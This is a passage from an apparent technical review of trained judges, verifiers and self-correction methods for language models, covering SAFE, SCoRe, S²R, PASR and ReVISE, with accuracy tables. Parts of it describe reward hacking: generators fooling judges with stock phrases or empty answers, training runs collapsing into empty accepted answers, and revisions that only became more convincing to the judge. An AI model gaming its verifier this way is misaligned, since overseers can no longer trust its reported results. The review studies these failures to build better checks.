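A label based on the final answer can teach a judge to approve bad reasoning. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) looked for this problem in three benchmarks whose questions require facts from several passages. One question asks which film won Lauren Bacall's spouse his only Oscar. The passages state that Humphrey Bogart won an Oscar for *The African Queen* and that he and Bacall starred in a radio series, but not that they were married. A generator that assumes the marriage, from memory or by guessing,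 gets the right answer through a step that the passages don't support.

Kwon and colleagues used a language model to flag questions whose answers it could not trace through the passages. It flagged 3–14% of the questions, depending on the benchmark, including some that were sound. Adding 5,300 of the flagged examples to their judge's training data lowered its average accuracy from 85.6% to 83.0%, because these examples trained it to accept unsupported steps.

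The programs that mark answers also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that rule-based programs for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer but reject 7–14% of right ones, often because of notation or formatting. On general science questions, they reject 42–65% of right answers. A gate trained on such labels may trigger revisions of right answers just because their format is unusual.

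Even accurate final-answer labels don't show a judge where a solution went wrong. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) address this by giving a model both the reference solution and the generator's attempt. The model then only has to compare the two, which is easier than finding the flaw unaided. They train a second copy of the model to produce the same verdict and explanation without seeing the reference.

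The test paired this judge with an 8B generator on mathematics problems that the generator solved less than 20% of the time, and allowed up to 20 rounds of revision. On the problems the generator sometimes solved, accuracy was 20.6% with an untrained 8B judge and 27.4% with the trained one. Training the judge on right-or-wrong verdicts alone helped only slightly. On science problems of similar difficulty, accuracy rose from 11.4% to 42.4%.

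Both the judge's verdicts and its explanations helped. When Wu and Raghunathan supplied the true verdict in every round, an untrained judge's explanations raised accuracy by 5.2 points over just stating that the answer seemed incorrect. The trained judge's explanations added another 3.2 points. The method still needs training questions with reference solutions.

### Facts the judge doesn't know

A judge can check a sum using the numbers in the question, but checking whether Aristotle could have used a laptop requires information about roughly when he lived. A small model holds fewer facts than a large one, so it may be unable to distinguish a false statement from a true one it hasn't learned.

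ART avoided much of this difficulty on StrategyQA because the dataset supplied both the facts and the subquestions, but even then the Truster added almost nothing. Most tasks come with neither facts nor subquestions. Shridhar and colleagues suggest that a language model could write the subquestions and that tools or databases could provide the facts, but they tested neither idea.

Judges that can't solve a problem also reject right answers to it. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that language models often judge a solution by solving the problem themselves and comparing the results. When judges rejected right answers to hard problems, 39.1% of the rejections involved a mistake in the judge's own solution. Gupta and Joshi report that a judge can reject 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

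A judge needs less stored knowledge when it has a text to check against. The SAFE judge is an 8B model that reads ten passages and checks each step of an answer as the generator writes it. In one case, the generator confused Lake Eden with a community called Eden and placed the lake in New York. The generator approved this step when it checked its own work, but the trained judge rejected it and cited another passage that places Lake Eden in Alberta.

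Kwon and colleagues also removed a necessary passage and trained the judge to write a search query when evidence was missing. Retrieving three passages with that query raised average accuracy from 44.9% to 85.8%. This shows that the judge can write useful queries, but it may not be necessary, since the researchers didn't compare its queries with a search based on the original question.

A program can do some of the checking for calculations. *T1* (2025) analyses a simplified case where the generator is right half the time and the system picks the highest-scoring of two or more answers. In this case, accuracy rises if a tool helps a small judge reject more of the wrong answers.

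### Artificial mistakes in training

The Asker learned from LLaMA 70B's real mistakes, because a program could label whole answers by their final result. A judge that has to explain what is wrong with a step needs examples in which someone has identified the error. Collecting these examples is slow, so researchers often create the errors themselves.

For SAFE, Kwon and colleagues started with 3,900 sound chains of reasoning. A much larger model then inserted specified kinds of errors, such as a repeated step or a claim that appears in none of the passages, to produce 7,600 faulty examples. The first judge trained on this data still had trouble with similar names and numerical comparisons. The researchers collected 848 hard cases of the kinds it got wrong, had the larger model label them, and retrained the judge.

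| Generator | No judge | Artificial errors only | With hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6% | 79.3% | 85.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.6% | 82.7% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0% | 83.3% | 84.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.7% | 85.2% | 85.6% |
| Average | 76.7% | 82.7% | 85.6% |

Artificial errors produced about two-thirds of the total gain, and the hard cases added 2.9 points. The benefit ranged from 0.4 points for Qwen2.5-14B to 6.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, and it was largest on MuSiQue, the benchmark with the longest chains of reasoning. Some of the improvement could come from more data, because no run replaced the hard cases with 848 more artificial errors. But the hard cases made up only about 7% of the training set, so the extra data probably doesn't explain most of the improvement.

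Artificial errors can also make a judge look better in testing than it is in use. Gupta and Joshi cite a trained mathematics judge, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The 2.0% figure doesn't show how often the judge would accept a generator's own mistakes, which may be more plausible than the corrupted answers.

### A judge much weaker than the generator

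Zhou and colleagues had 15 models, ranging from one with 2 billion parameters to GPT-4o, judge one another's answers. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a stronger generator. Both rates cover the same problems, because the researchers used only those that every generator had answered wrongly at least once.

Weak generators often contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes. A strong one might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so nothing later in the solution looks wrong. Judges accepted nearly all of the strong generators' right answers, but also most of their wrong ones.

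Stronger generators also make fewer mistakes. Suppose a generator gets 500 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a gate catches 68% of the errors and flags 10% of the right answers. At the BoolQ recovery and harm rates from the first section, revision gains 116 right answers, about two-thirds of the 175 that an oracle gate would gain. If a stronger generator gets only 100 wrong, and the gate catches 17% of those and flags 2% of the right answers, revision gains five right answers, one-seventh of the 35 that an oracle gate would gain.

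A larger judge may not solve this. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's advantage over Qwen2.5-7B as a judge shrank as the generator improved, because both judges missed more errors. Judging helped weaker generators most. When GPT-4o filtered Gemma2-9B's and Gemma2-27B's answers to moderately easy mathematics problems, the smaller model's deficit fell from 10.3 points to 2.5.

All of these judges relied on prompts, and training can partly make up for a judge's smaller size. In Wu and Raghunathan's experiment with the 8B generator, untrained 1.7B and 4B judges did no better than the generator judging itself. After training, the 4B judge brought accuracy to 26.4%, one point below the trained 8B judge. The trained 1.7B judge brought it to 21.7%, about the same as the untrained 8B judge.

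Nobody seems to have published a test that pairs a small trained gate with one of the strongest models of late 2026. The closest is probably Kwon and colleagues' test, which paired their 8B judge with two recent but smaller commercial models on 100 questions from each benchmark.

| Generator | Judge | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | None | 85% | 93% | 82% | 86.7% |
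| GPT-5.4 mini | SAFE | 97% | 93% | 80% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | None | 94% | 90% | 71% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | SAFE | 94% | 94% | 76% | 88.0% |

The average gains are ten and nine questions out of 300, and GPT-5.4 mini's gain comes entirely from one benchmark. Both are smaller than the 8.8 points that SAFE gained on average with the five open models. The judge was given the relevant passages, so even these results are weak evidence of how well a small gate can assess a much stronger model's mathematics unaided.

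A system can send some answers to a slower but more reliable check, such as a person or a much larger model. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) studies how to do this while limiting wrong answers accepted, right answers rejected, and calls to the reliable check. For a given generator and judge, keeping both kinds of error low may require more of these calls. With a strong generator, the small judge's verdicts are less informative, so the system has to call the reliable check more often.

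### Revising until the judge approves

Each extra attempt gives the generator another chance to be right, but it also gives the judge another chance to accept a wrong answer. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) pointed out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that more attempts can't lower the probability that the judge accepts a wrong answer. Accuracy therefore has a ceiling, however much compute the system uses.

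Iyengar gives an exact formula for the ceiling. For a given problem, let *A* be the probability that an attempt is right and the judge accepts it, and *B* the probability that it is wrong and the judge accepts it. If the attempts are independent and the system returns the first accepted answer, the chance of returning a right answer within *N* attempts is

*A*/(*A* + *B*) × [1 − (1 − *A* − *B*)^*N*].

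The part in square brackets is the chance that the judge accepts any answer, and it approaches 1 as *N* grows. The fraction in front is the ceiling, and *N* doesn't affect it. On a problem that the generator can't solve, *A* is zero, so any answer the judge accepts is wrong.

Suppose the generator has an 80% chance of solving each of 70 problems and cannot solve another 30. The judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The system tries again after every rejection and returns nothing if the judge rejects every attempt.

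| Attempts allowed | Right answers returned | Wrong answers returned | Share of returned answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.4 | 4.4 | 92% |
| 3 | 66.9 | 10.0 | 87% |
| 10 | 68.1 | 21.4 | 76% |
| 20 | 68.1 | 28.2 | 71% |

Attempts after the third add almost no right answers but keep adding wrong ones, nearly all of them on the 30 problems that the generator can't solve. The judge is exactly as accurate on the twentieth attempt as on the first, but the remaining problems are harder.

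If returning a wrong answer does as much harm as returning a right one does good, three attempts is the best limit in this example. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten on real programming problems. In SAFE, more than three retries per step similarly added little and sometimes lowered accuracy slightly.

The threshold should also depend on how many attempts remain. Iyengar tested this on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults, with a language model judging each proposed fix. When the generator had one attempt, accepting only fixes that scored at least 0.5 lowered the share of faults repaired from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the system threw away good fixes and could not try again. The best results came from using no judge with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

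Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking a majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges, instead of using one call, raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and the same change raised accuracy by 1.2 to 4.8 points, with the largest gain at 64 candidates. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that further sampling reduces random error but not an error that every sample shares.

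Real revisions depend on earlier attempts, because the generator usually sees its previous answer and the judge's comments. This can make the judge's scores less reliable. When Wu and Raghunathan used an untrained judge, its scores rose from round to round while accuracy stayed almost flat, so the revisions were mainly becoming more convincing to the judge.

When both judges accepted the same share of solutions, answers accepted by their trained judge were three to five times as likely to be right as those accepted by the other judge. The share of accepted answers that were right also increased over the rounds, the opposite of the pattern in the table above. The trained judge's comments probably helped the generator solve some problems that it had failed at first, which can't happen when the attempts are independent. Accuracy was still low, however, reaching 5.5% after 20 rounds on the problems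 that the generator had never solved in 32 tries.

### Text that wins approval without a solution

A judge can accept an answer that contains no reasoning. Gupta and Joshi describe tests in which the "answer" was a single symbol or a stock phrase that often opens a solution. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and GPT-4o 14.6%. Larger judges were not reliably better at rejecting them. Judges of this type normally have a reference answer to compare with, which a gate lacks, and they still accepted these answers.

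In one of the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, simple patterns fooled judges that write out an assessment in up to 77.9% of cases, while judges that output only a score remained robust. This favours most small gates, which also output only a score. But models that score individual steps can still respond to style. When researchers trained a generator to raise its score from one of these models, rephrasing the generator's solutions removed 43% of the increase.

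Training a generator against a judge tests the judge more severely than revision does. Training reinforces whatever the judge rewards, so a rare answer that the judge wrongly rewards can become the generator's usual one. In one experiment on competition mathematics, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed in this way, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Revision doesn't change the generator's parameters, so the judge can accept a meaningless answer only if the generator happens to write one.

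A simple program can reject empty answers before the judge sees them. In that experiment, empty answers made up 88% of the wrong answers that the judge accepted, so this filter would have blocked most of them, at least until training produced another kind of wrong answer that the judge accepted. It would not catch a fluent solution with a mistake in the plan, the kind of wrong answer that a strong generator is more likely to produce.

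## Models trained to check their own answers

Unlike a generator that judges its own answers, the Asker is a separate model that Shridhar and colleagues trained for the task. If its advantage comes from the training rather than from being a separate model, the same training might teach the generator to check its own answers, making a second model unnecessary.

### Separate or trained

ART's closest control is a 70B LLaMA model that Shridhar and colleagues trained as an Asker for the 70B LLaMA generator. The table shows GSM8K accuracy after revision but before the Truster chooses between the answers.

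| What decides whether to revise | LLaMA 70B | LLaMA 70B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first answers) | 59.7% | 58.9% |
| The generator, with a prompt | 59.8% | 58.8% |
| 13B Asker | 62.7% | 63.0% |
| 70B Asker | 63.6% | 63.8% |

The 70B Asker beat self-judgement by 3.8 points, and by 5.0 with the chat generator. The 13B Asker achieved about four-fifths of those gains, and the two Askers differ by only about 11 questions in each column. Training the Asker seems to matter much more than its size.

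Training changed the Asker's parameters while the original generator still wrote the answers and revisions. The system therefore used two models, and its results don't show that a generator can learn to judge itself. Both Askers also come from the LLaMA family, which leaves open whether a judge from another family would catch different errors. A 70B Asker has little practical use, because a 70B model fine-tuned to answer the questions scores 63.2% with a single call.

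ART does not test an untrained separate judge, so its comparison is incomplete. Wu and Raghunathan tested small, untrained separate judges, which did no better than the generator judging itself.

Shridhar and colleagues also trained 13B and 70B LLaMA models to each handle the whole pipeline in one sequence: asking the questions, deciding whether the answer resolved them, and revising it. Both did worse on GSM8K than models fine-tuned only to answer. They concluded that the full sequence is harder to generate than its separate parts. Later work suggests that the training method may also have contributed to the poor results.

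### Why copying examples isn't enough

The all-in-one models learned by imitating fixed examples. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of training on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model since surpassed, with competition problems from the MATH dataset. One version learned from the model's own successful revisions, and another from wrong answers paired with right answers to the same problem. The researchers then repeated both experiments with added examples in which a right answer stayed right.

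The harm and recovery rates below are calculated from the published shares of answers that changed. The last row shows SCoRe, the researchers' own method, which uses reinforcement learning.

| Training | First answer | After revision | Harm | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 30.0% | 9.7% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 35.4% | 12.1% |
| Successful revisions, plus right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 4.1% | 5.6% |
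| Wrong–right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 6.9% | 11.3% |
| Wrong–right pairs, plus right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 14.5% |

Training a model to imitate only successful revisions increased the harm rate, probably because every example began with a wrong answer. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed right fixed this, but in one case the model then stopped correcting anything.

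Imitation also trains a model on mistakes that differ from its own. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of answers but worse at correcting its own, which changed as it trained. Similarly, training on wrong–right pairs raised the share of another model's faulty programs that Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when the trained model revised its own programs on HumanEval, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

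A separate gate largely avoids this problem. The generator stays fixed while the gate is trained, so the answers the gate evaluates after training resemble the ones it was trained on.

### Rewarding a better second answer

Reinforcement learning lets a model practise on its own current mistakes, but it can still train the model not to revise. If the reward depends on the second answer being right, the model can write its best first answer and then repeat it. Havrilla and colleagues' reviser also learned to return every draft unchanged.

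SCoRe discourages this in two stages. In the first, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model can therefore earn more only by revising better. In the second stage both answers earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus for progress:

reward for the second answer = *c*₂ + α(*c*₂ − *c*₁),

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), a November study that trains SCoRe as a baseline, sets α to 10. Correcting an error then earns 11, keeping a right answer earns 1, and spoiling one costs 10.

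A model earns a total reward of 11 for correcting a wrong first answer but only 2 for getting both answers right, so it might earn more by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. That apparently didn't happen in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, where first-answer accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%. On the 500 test problems, revision corrected 29 wrong answers and made 7 right answers wrong. On HumanEval, revision raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%.

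Kumar and colleagues report a 23-point gain in accuracy after revision on MATH, but they measure it from the 41.4% that the untrained model scored after its revisions had made its answers worse overall. A fairer comparison is with the same model trained by reinforcement learning to answer once, which scored 61.8%. Learning to revise raised that by 2.6 points, to 64.4%, but required a second answer to every question. The final score was 62.6% without the progress bonus and 61.4% without the first stage of training.

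Revising an answer can still be a good use of compute. Voting over 16 answers and their 16 revisions for each problem raised accuracy by 10.5 points, compared with 7.4 points for voting over 32 independent answers.

SCoRe has no gate, since the model always receives an instruction that its solution might contain an error. Given how often its revisions fix wrong answers and spoil correct ones, revising raises expected accuracy whenever an answer has more than about a 14% chance of being wrong. A perfect gate would add only 1.4 points of accuracy but avoid 60% of the revisions. A model that has learned to revise safely could still benefit from a small separate gate, mainly because it would save compute.

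The method doesn't help every model. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025), it raised Qwen3-8B's average score on ten tasks from 60.9% to 64.0% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 55.9% to 48.2%.

### Rewarding checks and revisions along the way

In *S²R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a verdict after every attempt, which SCoRe does not do. The model tries again if the verdict is "incorrect" and stops if it is "correct".

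Ma and colleagues first trained the model to imitate examples containing one to four attempts at a problem. They built these examples using the model's own wrong answers and gave harder problems more attempts. They trained the model to write the checks and the final correct solution, but not the wrong attempts, so that it wouldn't learn to reproduce them.

They then compared two kinds of reinforcement learning. One gives a reward of 1 if the last answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The other rewards every attempt for being right and every check for agreeing with the answer key. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

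| Training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 35.3% | 35.6% |
| Imitating a stronger model's long reasoning | 39.5% | 42.0% | 58.4% |
| Imitating attempts and checks | 36.7% | 42.4% | 59.3% |
| Then rewarding every attempt and check | 38.2% | 44.2% | 62.0% |
| Then rewarding only the last answer | 40.3% | 44.1% | 62.4% |

Most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain of almost 27 points probably comes from ordinary training. The model had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and its publisher's instruction-trained version scores 59.9%. With equal amounts of example data, imitating checks worked slightly better than imitating long reasoning for the two Qwen models but scored 2.8 points lower for Llama. Reinforcement learning then added about two to four points. Rewarding the checks themselves made little difference for the Qwen models,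 and Llama did better without that reward.

Han and colleagues trained a model to revise its reasoning while still writing it, a method they call PASR. The model marks each revision as it makes it. To judge whether revising was worthwhile, the researchers compare the finished answer's score with the average score of several answers written without revision. The reward for revision is 1 if the answer is clearly better than that average, −1 if it is clearly worse, and −0.5 if it is about the same. For example, if the unrevised answers average 0.6, an answer that scores 0.9 earns 1, and one that scores 0.6 gets −0.5 for needless revision. Separate rewards cover accuracy and format.

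The average score rose from 60.9% to 69.1% for Qwen3-8B, which also used 41.6% fewer tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B it rose from 55.9% to 61.7%. The paper reports this second gain as 4.8 points, but its averages give 5.8. The comparison with unrevised answers helped, since Qwen2.5-7B reached only 56.2% when the researchers rewarded every revision regardless of its effect.

It is harder to say how much of PASR's gain comes from revision. For Qwen2.5-7B, two of the ten tasks produced about four-fifths of the gain, and accuracy on GSM8K didn't change. None of the comparison runs used reinforcement learning to reward accuracy alone. In a sample of 384 questions, PASR reportedly corrected 235 of the 267 (88%) that the original model got wrong. That sample can't be typical, because the benchmark averages imply a net recovery of at most about a fifth of the wrong answers.

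Imitation was again a poor substitute. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on examples of revision during writing lowered its average to 52.6%.

### Getting a probability from the generator

The break-even rule needs a probability that an answer is wrong, and a written verdict doesn't provide one. *ReVISE* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gets one by having the model choose between two special tokens at the end of its answer, one to stop and one to revise. The probabilities of these tokens show how confident the model is in the answer.

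Preference training raised the model's probability of producing the better of two continuations. In the first stage, stopping was better after a right answer and revising was better after a wrong one. In the second, the better continuation after a wrong answer was the revision token followed by the reference solution. On GSM8K, training a 1B Llama model in this order gave 28.1% accuracy, compared with 22.6% when it learned both tasks at once. The same model scored 26.2% after fine-tuning on reference solutions and its own right answers, without learning to check.

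The model's confidence is informative but far from reliable. Its AUROC was about 0.76, compared with 0.71 when the model learned to check and revise at the same time. Learning to revise in the second stage slightly reduced the model's ability to check, which suggests that the two tasks interfere with each other within one model.

Lee and colleagues also use the stop probability to weight votes. Suppose two of the answers to the cookie problem are 3, with stop probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, and another is 6, with a stop probability of 0.9. An ordinary vote returns 3, but the weighted vote returns 6 because 0.9 is greater than the combined 0.5 for 3. With eight answers per question, weighting raised accuracy from 33.2% to 33.9%, a gain of about nine questions.

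ReVISE revises whenever the revision token is more likely than the stop token. The same fixed threshold may have kept the yes-or-no Asker from ever requesting a revision. Users could choose a different threshold with the break-even rule.

How a model checks an answer also affects which mistakes it catches. Ma and colleagues found that models tend to check by solving the problem again, even when told not to. They compared this with confirming the answer without solving the problem again. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solving again caught 57% of wrong first answers and flagged 9% of right ones as wrong, while confirming caught 68% and flagged 17%.

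Ma and colleagues chose the confirming checks because they were more balanced, but balance doesn't always help. If a generator is right 80% of the time, the extra flags raise accuracy only when the recovery rate is at least about three times the harm rate. Confirming checks were right only 62% of the time overall, which is lower than their accuracy on either right or wrong first answers. Checks of later attempts must therefore have been less accurate than checks of first attempts, perhaps because problems that need several attempts are harder.

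### Training only the verdict

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* leaves revision out of the training. The model answers questions, then earns a reward only for correctly judging whether those answers are right. Each training batch contains equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table compares this method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the answers for the same number of training steps, and with alternating between the two. The figures are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

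| Qwen2.5 model | Trained to answer | Trained only to judge | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% (1,604 tokens) | 21.7% (1,227 tokens) | 22.7% |
| 3B | 28.5% (3,273 tokens) | 29.5% (1,936 tokens) | 29.4% |
| 7B | 38.9% (4,458 tokens) | 38.4% (1,152 tokens) | 40.3% |

Models trained only to judge answers solved problems about as well as models trained to answer, and they used fewer tokens. The 7B model used about a quarter as many, but it scored 11.7% on the 2025 AIME problems, compared with 18.1% for the model trained to answer. These gains appear in a single answer, so they require no gate, selector or second attempt.

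The skill also carried over to another model's answers. When the 1.5B model judged solutions by a distilled DeepSeek model, training it to judge its own answers raised its accuracy from 45.6% to 62.3%, while training it to answer left it at 45.9%. The advantage nearly disappeared for the 7B model, which reached 69.5% after learning to judge and 68.8% after learning to answer. The DeepSeek model is itself built on a Qwen model, so this is a weak test of judging unfamiliar work.

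The training leaves out questions that the model always answers wrongly. This makes learning more stable, but it means the model isn't trained on the questions where any answer it accepts will be wrong.

All these methods need an answer key during training, as the Asker did. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, trained Gemma 3 models without one. They used puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, and trained the models to prefer answers the models themselves had judged correct.

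One round of training on its own verdicts raised the 4B model from 31.0% to 40.7%, while one round on true labels raised it to 46.6%. The best self-training schedule reached 44.8%, compared with 53.3% for the best schedule with true labels. The 12B model reached 52.8% when it also criticised and revised its answers before training on them, close to the 53.6% it reached with true labels. The 1B model hardly improved. A model apparently has to be fairly good at a task before its own verdicts can replace true labels.

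### Checks inside a reasoning trace

Reasoning models, which write long reasoning traces before they answer, already check themselves many times. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used language models to label the steps in 1,260 traces, most of them from three reasoning models. On average, the reasoning models checked individual steps 19.1 times per trace and whole answers 6.1 times.

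The step checks were often useful. When a model explicitly corrected an earlier statement, the original was valid 64% of the time and the replacement 84%. About 20% of the replacements contributed to a right final answer, compared with 5% of the originals. Many of the statements that models corrected were already valid steps, though a valid step can still follow from an earlier mistake.

The models' comments on their own steps also gave some indication of whether those steps were valid. Steps they commented on favourably were valid 78.1% of the time, compared with 45.6% for steps they criticised. If a gate sent back every criticised step, almost half of the steps it sent back would be valid.

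Only 14.4% of faulty steps contributed to a wrong final answer. About 80% did not contribute to the final answer, often because the model abandoned that line of reasoning, and the other 6% contributed to a final answer that was still right. A separate judge that searches the trace for errors would therefore find many that didn't make the answer wrong, which is another reason to train a gate on final answers. The gate's task is also harder than the Asker's, because the generator has already made about 25 checks and the remaining errors are the ones those checks missed.

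### One model or two

The self-checking methods above all change the generator's parameters, while a separate judge also works with generators that its users can't retrain, such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 in ART's tests. A separate judge also avoids the competition between checking and revising seen in ReVISE.

A judge from another family might also make different mistakes. A model that misreads a question can easily misread it again when it checks the answer. But separate judges can share blind spots too, as Iyengar's judges did on MATH-500. A direct test would have a trained generator, an equally trained model from its family and one from another family check the same wrong answers, but none of the experiments described here includes such a test.

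The argument that a generator prefers its own text is weaker, since the study of self-preference described earlier found no clear sign of it.

A generator has an advantage in judging its own answer because it already has every fact it used, whereas a small judge may lack some of them. This doesn't help when the generator is confidently wrong about a fact.

The generator's internal states may be more useful than its own verdicts on its answers. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, regeneration worked better when guided by a small classifier trained on those states.

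Jeon and colleagues' classifier, however, did very well using the internal states of a different, much smaller model instead of the generator's own. The two studies used different generators and problems, so they don't show which source of information is better.

A classifier that reads the generator's internal states adds almost no compute and leaves the answers unchanged, but it needs access to those states and may need retraining whenever the generator changes. A judge that reads only the text can work with any generator, though its threshold may need resetting.
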